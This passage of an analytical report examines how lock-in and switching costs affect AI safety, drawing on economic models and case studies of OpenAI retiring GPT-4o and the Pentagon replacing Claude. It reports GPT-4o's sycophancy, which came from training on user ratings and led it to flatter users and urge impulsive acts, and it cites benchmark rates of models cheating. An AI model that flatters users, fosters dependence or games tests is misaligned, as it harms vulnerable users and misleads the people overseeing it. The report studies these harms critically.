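In this example, cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 reduces expected harm by about 27%, and eliminating it reduces expected harm by about 43%. Portability alone does not achieve the best outcome for society, which is no harm. Expected harm is still 0.21 when switching is free, because monitoring costs money even when the deployer can use the results, and the provider risks a penalty only for the 30% of harms that leave evidence.

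Burnat and Davidson show that independent audits eliminate the harm when the audit term and the switching cost are both 1. Solving the equations again with a switching cost of 9, a case the paper's table omits, gives the same result. An audit term of about 0.42 is enough at any switching cost. The minimum standard of openness already gives an 18% chance of evidence, and the auditors have to raise the provider's exposure to the equivalent of a 60% chance.

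That figure depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty were half as large, the audit term would have to be about 1.02, so even a term of 1 would fall slightly short. Burnat and Davidson also warn that audits can themselves become paperwork if the auditors depend on the provider for access or both sides mainly want to look rigorous. Such an audit would add little to *Δ*.

Audits work in the model because they expose the provider to penalties without relying on the deployer. Mandatory incident reports, liability for actual harm, and a stricter standard of openness have the same advantage. Raising the minimum openness from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers expected harm to 0.21 even when lock-in is total, about the level reached by abolishing switching costs under the old standard.

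The deployer in the example monitors because it bears all the harm. If the harm fell entirely on third parties, the deployer would not monitor at any switching cost, and expected harm would be 0.42 in every row of the table. Portability would then not reduce the harm, as in the earlier example of the worker, but an audit term of 0.42 would still eliminate it.

Burnat and Davidson's model cannot test whether having locked-in customers makes a provider more careful. It has one provider and one round, so the provider never faces a rival's release and has no future profits to protect. The provider also earns the same income from adoption however safe its AI model is.

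### When customers pay for safety

If customers pay more for a safer model, lock-in may not affect safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell.

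The agencies, not the provider, bear the direct cost of accidents, such as wrong advice about cancelling a booking. The provider still has a reason to prevent accidents, because an agency will pay a higher fee for a model that causes fewer of them. More safety data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the one before.

Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, including the provider's. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. If the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, Tsoy's formulas imply that two agencies would each aim for about 15% more safety data than the joint optimum, and five agencies for about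 53% more.

Stronger competition can nevertheless reduce safety. Under the same assumptions, each firm in a market of five aims for about 17% less safety than each firm in a market of two, because a smaller firm gains less from avoiding accidents.

The provider may invest too little in safety. Suppose more safety training would cost it $100 and save five agencies $30 each, or $150 in total. If the provider can bargain for only half of the savings, it would collect $75, which is less than the training costs, so it does not do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for it together, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has decided. If the agencies also do their own training, they make up for what the provider left out and the final product is just as safe, but all five pay for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the agencies leave safety to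 the provider, its underinvestment makes the product less safe.

Tsoy's main model has a single provider, but an appendix sketches a version with several. It includes a switching cost, because otherwise the providers would undercut each other until none made money and they left the market. In this version, competition lowers fees but does not change how much anyone invests in safety.

Lock-in can raise the total fee an agency pays for a model without changing how much more it pays for a safety improvement. Suppose a model saves an agency $100 a month compared with using no AI, and the provider can bargain for half of what the agency gains over its next-best option. If there is no other provider, the fee is $50, and a safety improvement that increases the saving to $110 raises the fee to $55. If the agency could switch to a rival whose model would save it $80 after the rival's fee and the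 cost of moving, the fee falls to half of $20, or $10, and the same safety improvement raises it to $15. The provider earns an extra $5 from the improvement in both cases.

The result holds only if the agency recognises the safer model and the provider is ahead of its rivals. If a rival's model would save the agency $105, the provider has no bargaining power until its own model would save more. Raising that saving from $100 to $110 would then bring in only $2.50, but it would also win the customer. The bargaining analysis also assumes that fees cover the provider's fixed costs. Tsoy notes that a very strict safety rule could drive a provider out of the market, and a provider that earns $10 from each agency would be driven out sooner than one that earns $50.

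An agency could also switch from the provider's model to an open one. Tsoy calculates that the resulting product would generally be less safe, because the agency would lose the provider's safety work and would not always find it worthwhile to replace all of it.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a law shifts existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost and nobody's investment changes. Liability for harm that neither party previously paid for increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If training cannot, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall. The model covers only everyday errors that more data can reduce, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

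### Newcomers under less scrutiny

Lock-in also affects which companies customers end up with, and some companies may be under more pressure to be safe than others. *Safety versus performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2025) compares an established company with one trying to enter the market. Each has a stock of training data and chooses how much of it to use for performance and how much for safety, two goals that partly conflict. A company's reputation suffers if its model falls below a safety standard. The standard is stricter for the established company, because regulations tend to target models trained with more resources and the public pays more attention to companies with many users.

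Because its safety standard is lower, the newcomer can use more of its data for performance and can match the established company with less data. When the established company has only a little data, the newcomer has no advantage and needs about as much. Above that level, the amount the newcomer needs grows with the 0.75 power of the established company's data, assuming a rate of improvement estimated from real language models. For example, if the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs only 8 times as much. Eventually the newcomer's requirement stops growing, because the established company's safety standard limits its performance and more data barely helps. The newcomer's advantage shrinks as its own safety standard approaches the established company's.

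Jagadeesan and colleagues model how hard it is to enter the market, and their model does not determine how much companies invest in safety overall. It also has no switching costs, so a newcomer can enter as soon as its AI model performs better. With lock-in, the newcomer's AI model would have to be better by enough to outweigh the switching costs. Lock-in would then keep more customers with the established company, which is under closer scrutiny. This would be good for safety if scrutiny makes large companies more careful.

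Gray Swan's cheating rates give that assumption only mixed support. The model with the lowest rate came from OpenAI, the largest provider by paying consumers, but the model with the highest came from Google, which is also an established company. Lock-in would also protect a large company that is careless about safety from a smaller, more careful competitor.

### Why the models disagree

Safety affects what customers pay in Tsoy's model but not in Burnat and Davidson's, which is the most important difference between the two. In both models, the customer can see how much the provider has done to prevent harm. Tsoy's customers are agencies that negotiate a fee reflecting this effort, so the provider profits from each improvement even if the agencies are locked in. Burnat and Davidson's customer is a deployer that pays the same amount regardless, so only penalties give the provider a reason to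 act. Penalties require evidence, which the deployer has less reason to collect when it cannot switch providers.

Real contracts probably lie between the two. A bank that tests a model for months before signing can bargain over the errors it finds. It has much less chance to bargain over faults that appear only after its staff have built their work around the model, and Burnat and Davidson's account fits these later faults best.

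The models also differ in who suffers when something goes wrong. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers leave because bad quality hurts them. In Tsoy's, agencies pay for accidents and so pay to avoid them. When only strangers are harmed, customers do not leave, monitor or pay more, so the argument that lock-in weakens safety by reducing customers' power over providers no longer holds. The racing argument still applies to such harms, since a provider that is less afraid of losing customers can more easily delay a dangerous model. But the provider still needs a motive to be cautious, such as the prospect of liability, a withdrawal order or a disaster that would hurt the provider too.

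Competition between providers matters most for the hopeful prediction. Burnat and Davidson's model has no rival provider, and in Tsoy's extension a rival affects only the fee. In neither can a provider lose customers by releasing an AI model late. That risk is the main pressure in the racing model, and lock-in could relieve it. The AI market has customers who can be locked in, providers who race to release, and harm to third parties, but no formal model discussed here combines all three.

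Nobody has fitted any of these models to data on how providers behave. Burnat and Davidson describe their example as an illustration, and its switching cost of 9 does not correspond to any number of weeks or dollars. The 0.75 power in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model is based on a measured rate of improvement for language models, but the gap in scrutiny between large and small companies is an assumption.

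A rule that made it easier to switch providers would help test Burnat and Davidson's account against Tsoy's. If Burnat and Davidson are right, deployers covered by the rule would monitor their models more closely and have fewer incidents, whereas if Tsoy is right, they would pay lower fees but have as many incidents as before. Researchers would have to count the incidents independently, because deployers that monitor more closely also find incidents they would otherwise have missed.

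## OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers abandon a product once they learn that it is bad for them. People who grow attached to a chatbot may instead defend it even when its maker considers it harmful to some of them. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4o. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it within days, after users protested. It withdrew the model again in February 2026 and did not reverse that decision.

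### From launch to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any model except the original. Part of its appeal came from how OpenAI trained it. The company showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*. People involved said staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users.

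An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 took this too far. The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. Three days later, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which the Journal reported was still prone to flattery.

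On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) recorded that old conversations opened in the new model. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. By 12 August it was in the menu on every paid plan, but free users did not get it back. Altman had by then also pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

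On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that testing had begun. He said that the system switched models for individual messages and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional support might therefore get an answer from GPT-5 when they most wanted GPT-4o.

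On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Users protested again, but this time the company kept to its date.

### Why OpenAI wanted it gone

OpenAI (2026) publicly gave only commercial and practical reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had missed, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. In internal meetings, officials also said that OpenAI had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move its users to safer models, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the Journal.

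Shortly before the retirement, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and said that most involved GPT-4o. That count is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular, because it was the default model in the world's most popular chatbot for over a year and would probably account for most of the cases even if it were no worse than its competitors.

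OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is more informative because it directly compares answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated the models' replies to difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI decided what counted as undesired and deliberately chose hard cases, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. Even so, the differences are large and favor GPT-5 in all three categories.

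The evidence on emotional reliance is less clear. OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have worsened these outcomes, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

### How many people 0.1% was

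OpenAI did not convert its 0.1% into a number of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The Journal reported that it could be hundreds of thousands. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the news site Dataconomy, and 0.1% of that would be 800,000. The true number was probably between 100,000 and 800,000, because fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week.

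The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could still choose it. Only paying customers had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Someone who used GPT-4o twice a week would also be missing from the count on most days. By January, the rerouting had been replacing some of its answers for four months, which may have driven away people who used it for emotional conversations.

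### What the protesters said they had lost

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English posts shared on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13% expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work, 27% expressed attachment to it, and 6% expressed both. Most posts fitted none of Lai's categories.

People who depended on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built procedures around its output. They described having to relearn prompts and routines, as with any change of model, and having no time to prepare made this harder. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Many also thought GPT-5 was a poor replacement, less creative and less pleasant to work with, and some pointed out that they had paid for a choice of models.

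Users attached to GPT-4o wrote about grief. Some had named their chatbot, and one wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others said it had helped them through anxiety or depression. The Journal interviewed a man who credited GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing the model could resemble losing a friend, and that socially isolated people may benefit from practising conversation with a friendly chatbot. A company that removes the model should consider these benefits, even though they don't cancel the harms alleged in the lawsuits.

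Lai also found that anger about the way OpenAI had acted was partly separate from grief. Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", 52% made rights claims. Lai treats this figure as suggestive because the sample is small. The link between such language and rights claims may also be partly a result of the method, since someone who writes that a company "forced" a new model on them is already close to making a complaint about rights.

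Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11% cited personalised support or a shared history of work, and most of those also cited the relationship, which makes it hard to separate the time these users had invested in the model from their attachment to it.

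In 46% of the posts containing demands, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42% they asked for continued access to GPT-4o, in 21% they objected to rerouting and other changes to the model's behaviour, and in just 1% they asked for compensation or similar redress. OpenAI could have met some of these demands without keeping GPT-4o.

Wu's percentages are provisional. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts. Wu has so far checked the results for the reasons on a sample of 200 posts, but has not yet run the same checks on the demands.

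### What protest posts cannot show

Neither study can show how many users were attached to GPT-4o, a number that matters when deciding how to withdraw a model. Both collected posts through a hashtag used to ask OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, so they miss people who switched to GPT-5 gladly or without complaint. The percentages also describe posts rather than people, so someone who posted fifty times counts fifty times. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged ten posts each. Lai points out that people writing for an audience may also exaggerate their grief.

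Small differences in method greatly change the results. For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) searched for the model's name instead of the protest hashtag and collected 150 posts from the first two days after the August removal. Naito found attachment in 38% of the English posts, compared with Lai's 27%, and in 78% of the Japanese posts. Naito attributes the gap between languages to Japanese culture placing more weight on relationships, but it could also reflect who uses X in each country, since over 90% of the posts came from that platform.

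Naito argues that attachment shortens the time regulators and providers have to change a model, because once enough people regard it as a companion, they experience even a safety update as the loss of a friend. This is plausible, and the August reversal fits it, but the study does not test it. Naito did not ask anyone whether they would accept regulation, and people who resent a company for replacing a model might think differently about a safety order from a public body.

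OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million users. The estimate covers every model, and OpenAI has not said how many of these people used GPT-4o. OpenAI also warned that searches for such rare behaviour flag many people who don't show it.

### What had changed between the models

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running 14 scripted conversations five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The scripts covered situations such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to the chatbot. An AI judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures. The table gives the average scores for the oldest and newest models.

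| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 9.91 | 9.89 |

The differences in empathy and boundaries were too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. Some serious failures don't show up in the averages. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

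The result on crises agrees with what OpenAI's clinicians found, but the result on empathy is less convincing. All the models scored close to 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to detect a difference that users might feel strongly. Keeman and Keeman used their own company's scoring system, which nobody has yet validated against human experts. They also tested a small version of GPT-5, whereas GPT-4o's last users were moving to GPT-5.2. The protesters were comparing months of conversation in ChatGPT, while the test used ten-message conversations with no shared history.

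Keeman and Keeman suggest that people preferred GPT-4o because its replies varied more and they remembered the best ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it inspired no comparable movement. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained the newer models to discourage exclusive attachment. One of OpenAI's sample replies tells a user who prefers AI to people that they deserve connection with others too. A reply like this can be empathetic and still disappoint someone who wants a companion.

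### Attachment as a switching cost

Attachment is harder for customers to reduce than other switching costs. A worker can learn to use another model, and a company can rewrite its prompts, but someone who believes that their companion exists only in GPT-4o gains nothing by exporting the chat history. Lai found few posts about moving to a competitor, and only 2% of the posts Wu studied were mainly about alternatives. But the researcher Jaime Banks found that when the companion app Soulmate closed, some users recreated their companion on another service because they thought of it as a character that could move, and portability would help these users.

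The average switching cost is a poor guide to how much resistance a model's withdrawal will meet. Suppose that 999 users out of 1,000 would each pay $1 to avoid changing models and the remaining user would pay $1,000. The average is only about $2, but that one user has about as much at stake as the other 999 combined, and far more reason than any of them to sign a petition or submit questions to a company's public question session. At Altman's session in October 2025, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others.

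A small, determined group of users attached to GPT-4o could win its return in August partly because OpenAI was still running it for developers through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model, and could restore it to the menu almost at once. These users were not solely responsible for the reversal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes others who were angry about broken workflows, or suspected that GPT-5 was sending their questions to cheaper models. When Altman called the sudden removal a mistake, he mentioned both people's attachment and their workflows.

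The same training made GPT-4o both dangerous and hard for users to give up. OpenAI had trained it on what people liked, and many people like a chatbot that agrees with them. Unlike a data leak, which gives customers a reason to leave, dependence on a chatbot gives some of the users at greatest risk a reason to stay. Two weeks after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies, but it kept the older model available to paying customers for almost six more months.

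A customer attached to a particular model will not necessarily stay with its provider once that model is retired. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users who had stayed with ChatGPT only for that model had less reason to prefer GPT-5.2 to Claude or Gemini. A provider that retires such a model therefore risks losing the customers who had been least likely to leave, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the model running despite its faults.

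### What notice and overlap achieved

The two removals differed in several ways besides notice.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Overlap with a GPT-5 model | None | About six months, for paying users |
| Position of GPT-4o beforehand | Default model | Chosen by 0.1% of users each day |
| Replacement | GPT-5 at launch | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
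| Result | OpenAI restored it within days | The removal stood |

The overlap probably helped people who used GPT-4o for work. They could try their prompts on the newer models while they kept using the old one, so learning the new models no longer had to interrupt their work. OpenAI also had time to respond to complaints, and it says feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

Two weeks' notice did not make the protest smaller. Wu found that posting rose quickly after the January announcement and peaked around the retirement. Users had time to organise, and the Journal reported that by the week of the retirement, over half a dozen petitions had drawn more than 20,000 signers in total. The notice also let attached users say goodbye, which some had complained they could not do in August.

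Most users never had the six months of overlap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Free users lost GPT-4o in August without a choice, and paying users who did nothing got GPT-5 by default. The fall to 0.1% therefore doesn't show that the February removal succeeded because the overlap had persuaded nearly everyone to move on. OpenAI may also have been more determined by February, with the lawsuits pending and a better replacement available. Two removals of one model are too few to separate these explanations.

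Fifteen days' notice was also shorter than users had reason to expect. Platformer had called for at least several months, except where a model risks catastrophic harm, and Altman had promised plenty of notice. Business and education customers had 64 days, until 3 April, to keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that they had built, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI still lets those customers turn on selected older models for a limited time while they adapt, according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. But individuals who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 had to move again when OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March.

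GPT-4o remained available through the API, and some users built their own chat programs around it. But Wu notes that OpenAI removed the continuously updated ChatGPT version from the API on 17 February, and that the newest remaining fixed version dates from November 2024. After that, users attached to the GPT-4o of 2025 could use only an earlier version.

A longer overlap is less safe, because the people most at risk keep using the model in the meantime. Rerouting reduced that risk but provoked more protest. OpenAI could also have closed GPT-4o to new users in August and kept it for existing ones, which would have spared them an abrupt loss while their number shrank on its own. Instead, anyone who bought a subscription could start using it and become attached.

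Nobody has published evidence on how GPT-4o's users fared after February. Subscription records can't show whether they left ChatGPT. If they made up 2% of subscribers and all of them cancelled, the share of December's customers still paying in June would fall by at most two points. A drop that small would be hard to separate from the effect of the boycott over the Pentagon agreement, which began two weeks after the retirement. OpenAI could learn more by comparing signs of distress in the same users' conversations before and after the change, but this would miss those who left, who may include the people most upset by the loss.

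## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began removing Anthropic's Claude from its networks, although many of its staff preferred Claude to the alternatives. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o also took a model away from customers who wanted to keep it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the best-documented case of a large organisation giving up one of the most capable AI models under orders. Anthropic sued, so court records cover much that would otherwise be known only from press reports.

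### The dispute and the rulings

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side contests. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws.

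Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over the department. Officials also thought it unworkable to argue with a company over individual uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, and Anthropic refused. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

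Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. The California court suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August it ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the second law, refused in April to suspend the designation made under that law. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model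 would shut down during an operation. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Of the two designations, only the one under the second law therefore stands for now. The migration didn't depend on either ruling. The California court left the department free to move to other suppliers even while it suspended the measures.

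### The only model on classified networks

In early 2026, Claude was still the only AI model on the military's classified systems, partly because of the Pentagon's own rules. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret clearance for its facilities. In late 2024 it became the first AI company to meet the requirements for classified work, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Claude was available on the classified systems through Palantir, a company that builds data software for governments. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only for unclassified work.

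Certification, the security approval a system needs before the military can use it, raises switching costs and keeps rivals out. A company with an equally good model could not sell it for use on a classified network until it had passed the same reviews. The Pentagon had no other supplier to switch to, whereas a private company can usually buy a replacement model the same day.

Rivals had also been slower to place their engineers with customers, according to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, who acknowledged that Anthropic was "deeply embedded". Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, recounts how Michael came to see this as a danger. After US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic described the question as routine.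 Michael wondered what would happen if the model refused a request during the next raid, and told Hegseth that the department had no alternative.

Officials knew by February that replacing Claude would be hard. One told reporters that any break with Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Another conceded that the change would be massively disruptive.

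### Six months to leave

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

The Pentagon was using Claude in a war with Iran and could not remove it that quickly. The military's Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds, relied on the model to help identify and rank targets. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

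In March, a Reuters report in Air Force Times described staff who were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still building automated workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting a settlement. Contractors were debating whether to commit to a rival or to remove Claude in a way that would let them return to it quickly. Most of these people spoke anonymously, and the report does not indicate how common such delays were.

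Delay of this kind is not good evidence of high switching costs, because people who expect the government to reverse an order will be slow to obey it even if obeying takes little work. Suppose rebuilding a workflow takes 40 hours and an engineer sees an even chance that the two sides will settle before the deadline. An engineer who starts now will certainly spend the 40 hours, while one who waits will spend 20 on average, provided enough time remains to do the work later. Waiting was a reasonable bet in March. On the morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

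The migration still went ahead. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude*. By April generals and commanders were calling small defence AI companies, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

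In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to a Breaking Defense report cited in TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). TechNews says this was earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline. The 180 days in the March memo also ended on 1 September, so the Pentagon had probably extended its deadline by then.

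On 10 September, nine days after the original deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move was complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Palantir work, including Maven, had moved "months ago" and that Michael expected to finish the rest by the end of September. On that schedule, the migration would take just under seven months from the March memo.

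Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in presenting the move as a success. The 90% figure is also ambiguous, because it could refer to systems, users or requests. If it refers to systems, the remaining 10% may include those that are hardest to switch.

### What the switch cost, part by part

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that the model itself was simple to replace. Anthropic supplies the military with a fixed copy of Claude and has no access to it afterwards, so engineers did not have to replace a live connection to the company.

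Security approval looked like the slowest part of replacing Claude. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Counting from March 2026, certification would end between March and September 2027. If "months ago" means at least two months, Maven had moved off Claude by early July, about four months after the memo.

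Saunders may have been describing an ordinary application in the normal queue. The Pentagon runs its own approval process and could move the replacements to the front, which a bank waiting for a regulator's approval cannot do. Three rivals also had a head start because they were already negotiating over classified work in February. Another possibility is that reviewers examined the replacements less thoroughly than they had examined Claude, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they did. Faster approval saves money only if the tests still find the faults they are meant to find.

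The Pentagon would have had to do some of the approval work even if it had stayed with Anthropic, so that part was not a switching cost. The California court notes that engineers cannot update a Claude model as they would ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Switching added the work of vetting a new company, most of which does not recur. Once the department has approved OpenAI and xAI, moving work between them takes much less effort than the first move away from Claude.

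Rebuilding the work around the model probably cost more than the installation. According to Air Force Times, Maven used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. The cost of the rebuild is not public, though Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion in total. Other developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

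Some staff had no immediate substitute. One official said that people were answering questions about large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Analysts can still get answers this way, but more slowly. A count of migrated systems would not measure that delay, so the 90% figure could be accurate and still leave out a good deal of lost work.

Removing Claude might have done more damage if the military had handed whole jobs to it. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that on classified networks Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons. Without Claude, people could do the task another way.

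The last switching cost was the loss of skill in working with Claude. Staff had spent months learning which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones, and so would trust it too much at first. Workers in the Marvin experiment did this after an update and lost a few cents, but a military analyst with the same habits might miss an error in a list of targets. Error rates from before and after the change would show whether this happened at the Pentagon, but none are public.

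Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He is an official with a stake in the matter, and his summary conflicts with what contractors told Reuters in March, when one called Claude the best model and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers. Both accounts could be right, because the models that staff used in September were newer than those the contractors had compared, and the department had little reason to keep installing the latest Claude while it was removing the product. Six months of general progress may have made up for much of what users lost in the switch.

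Another official told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and finishing work in 20 minutes that took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, which could not run custom agents or connect to an inbox. Putting Claude back on the platform would not have removed those limits, so the twelvefold difference cannot be attributed to Claude alone.

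### Power on both sides

While the Pentagon had no alternative, Anthropic could keep terms that the Pentagon disliked. Its two limits are a form of third-party safety, because they protect people under surveillance and people whom a weapon might hit by mistake but give the buyer nothing it values. A customer with several equally good suppliers would probably choose one without such limits.

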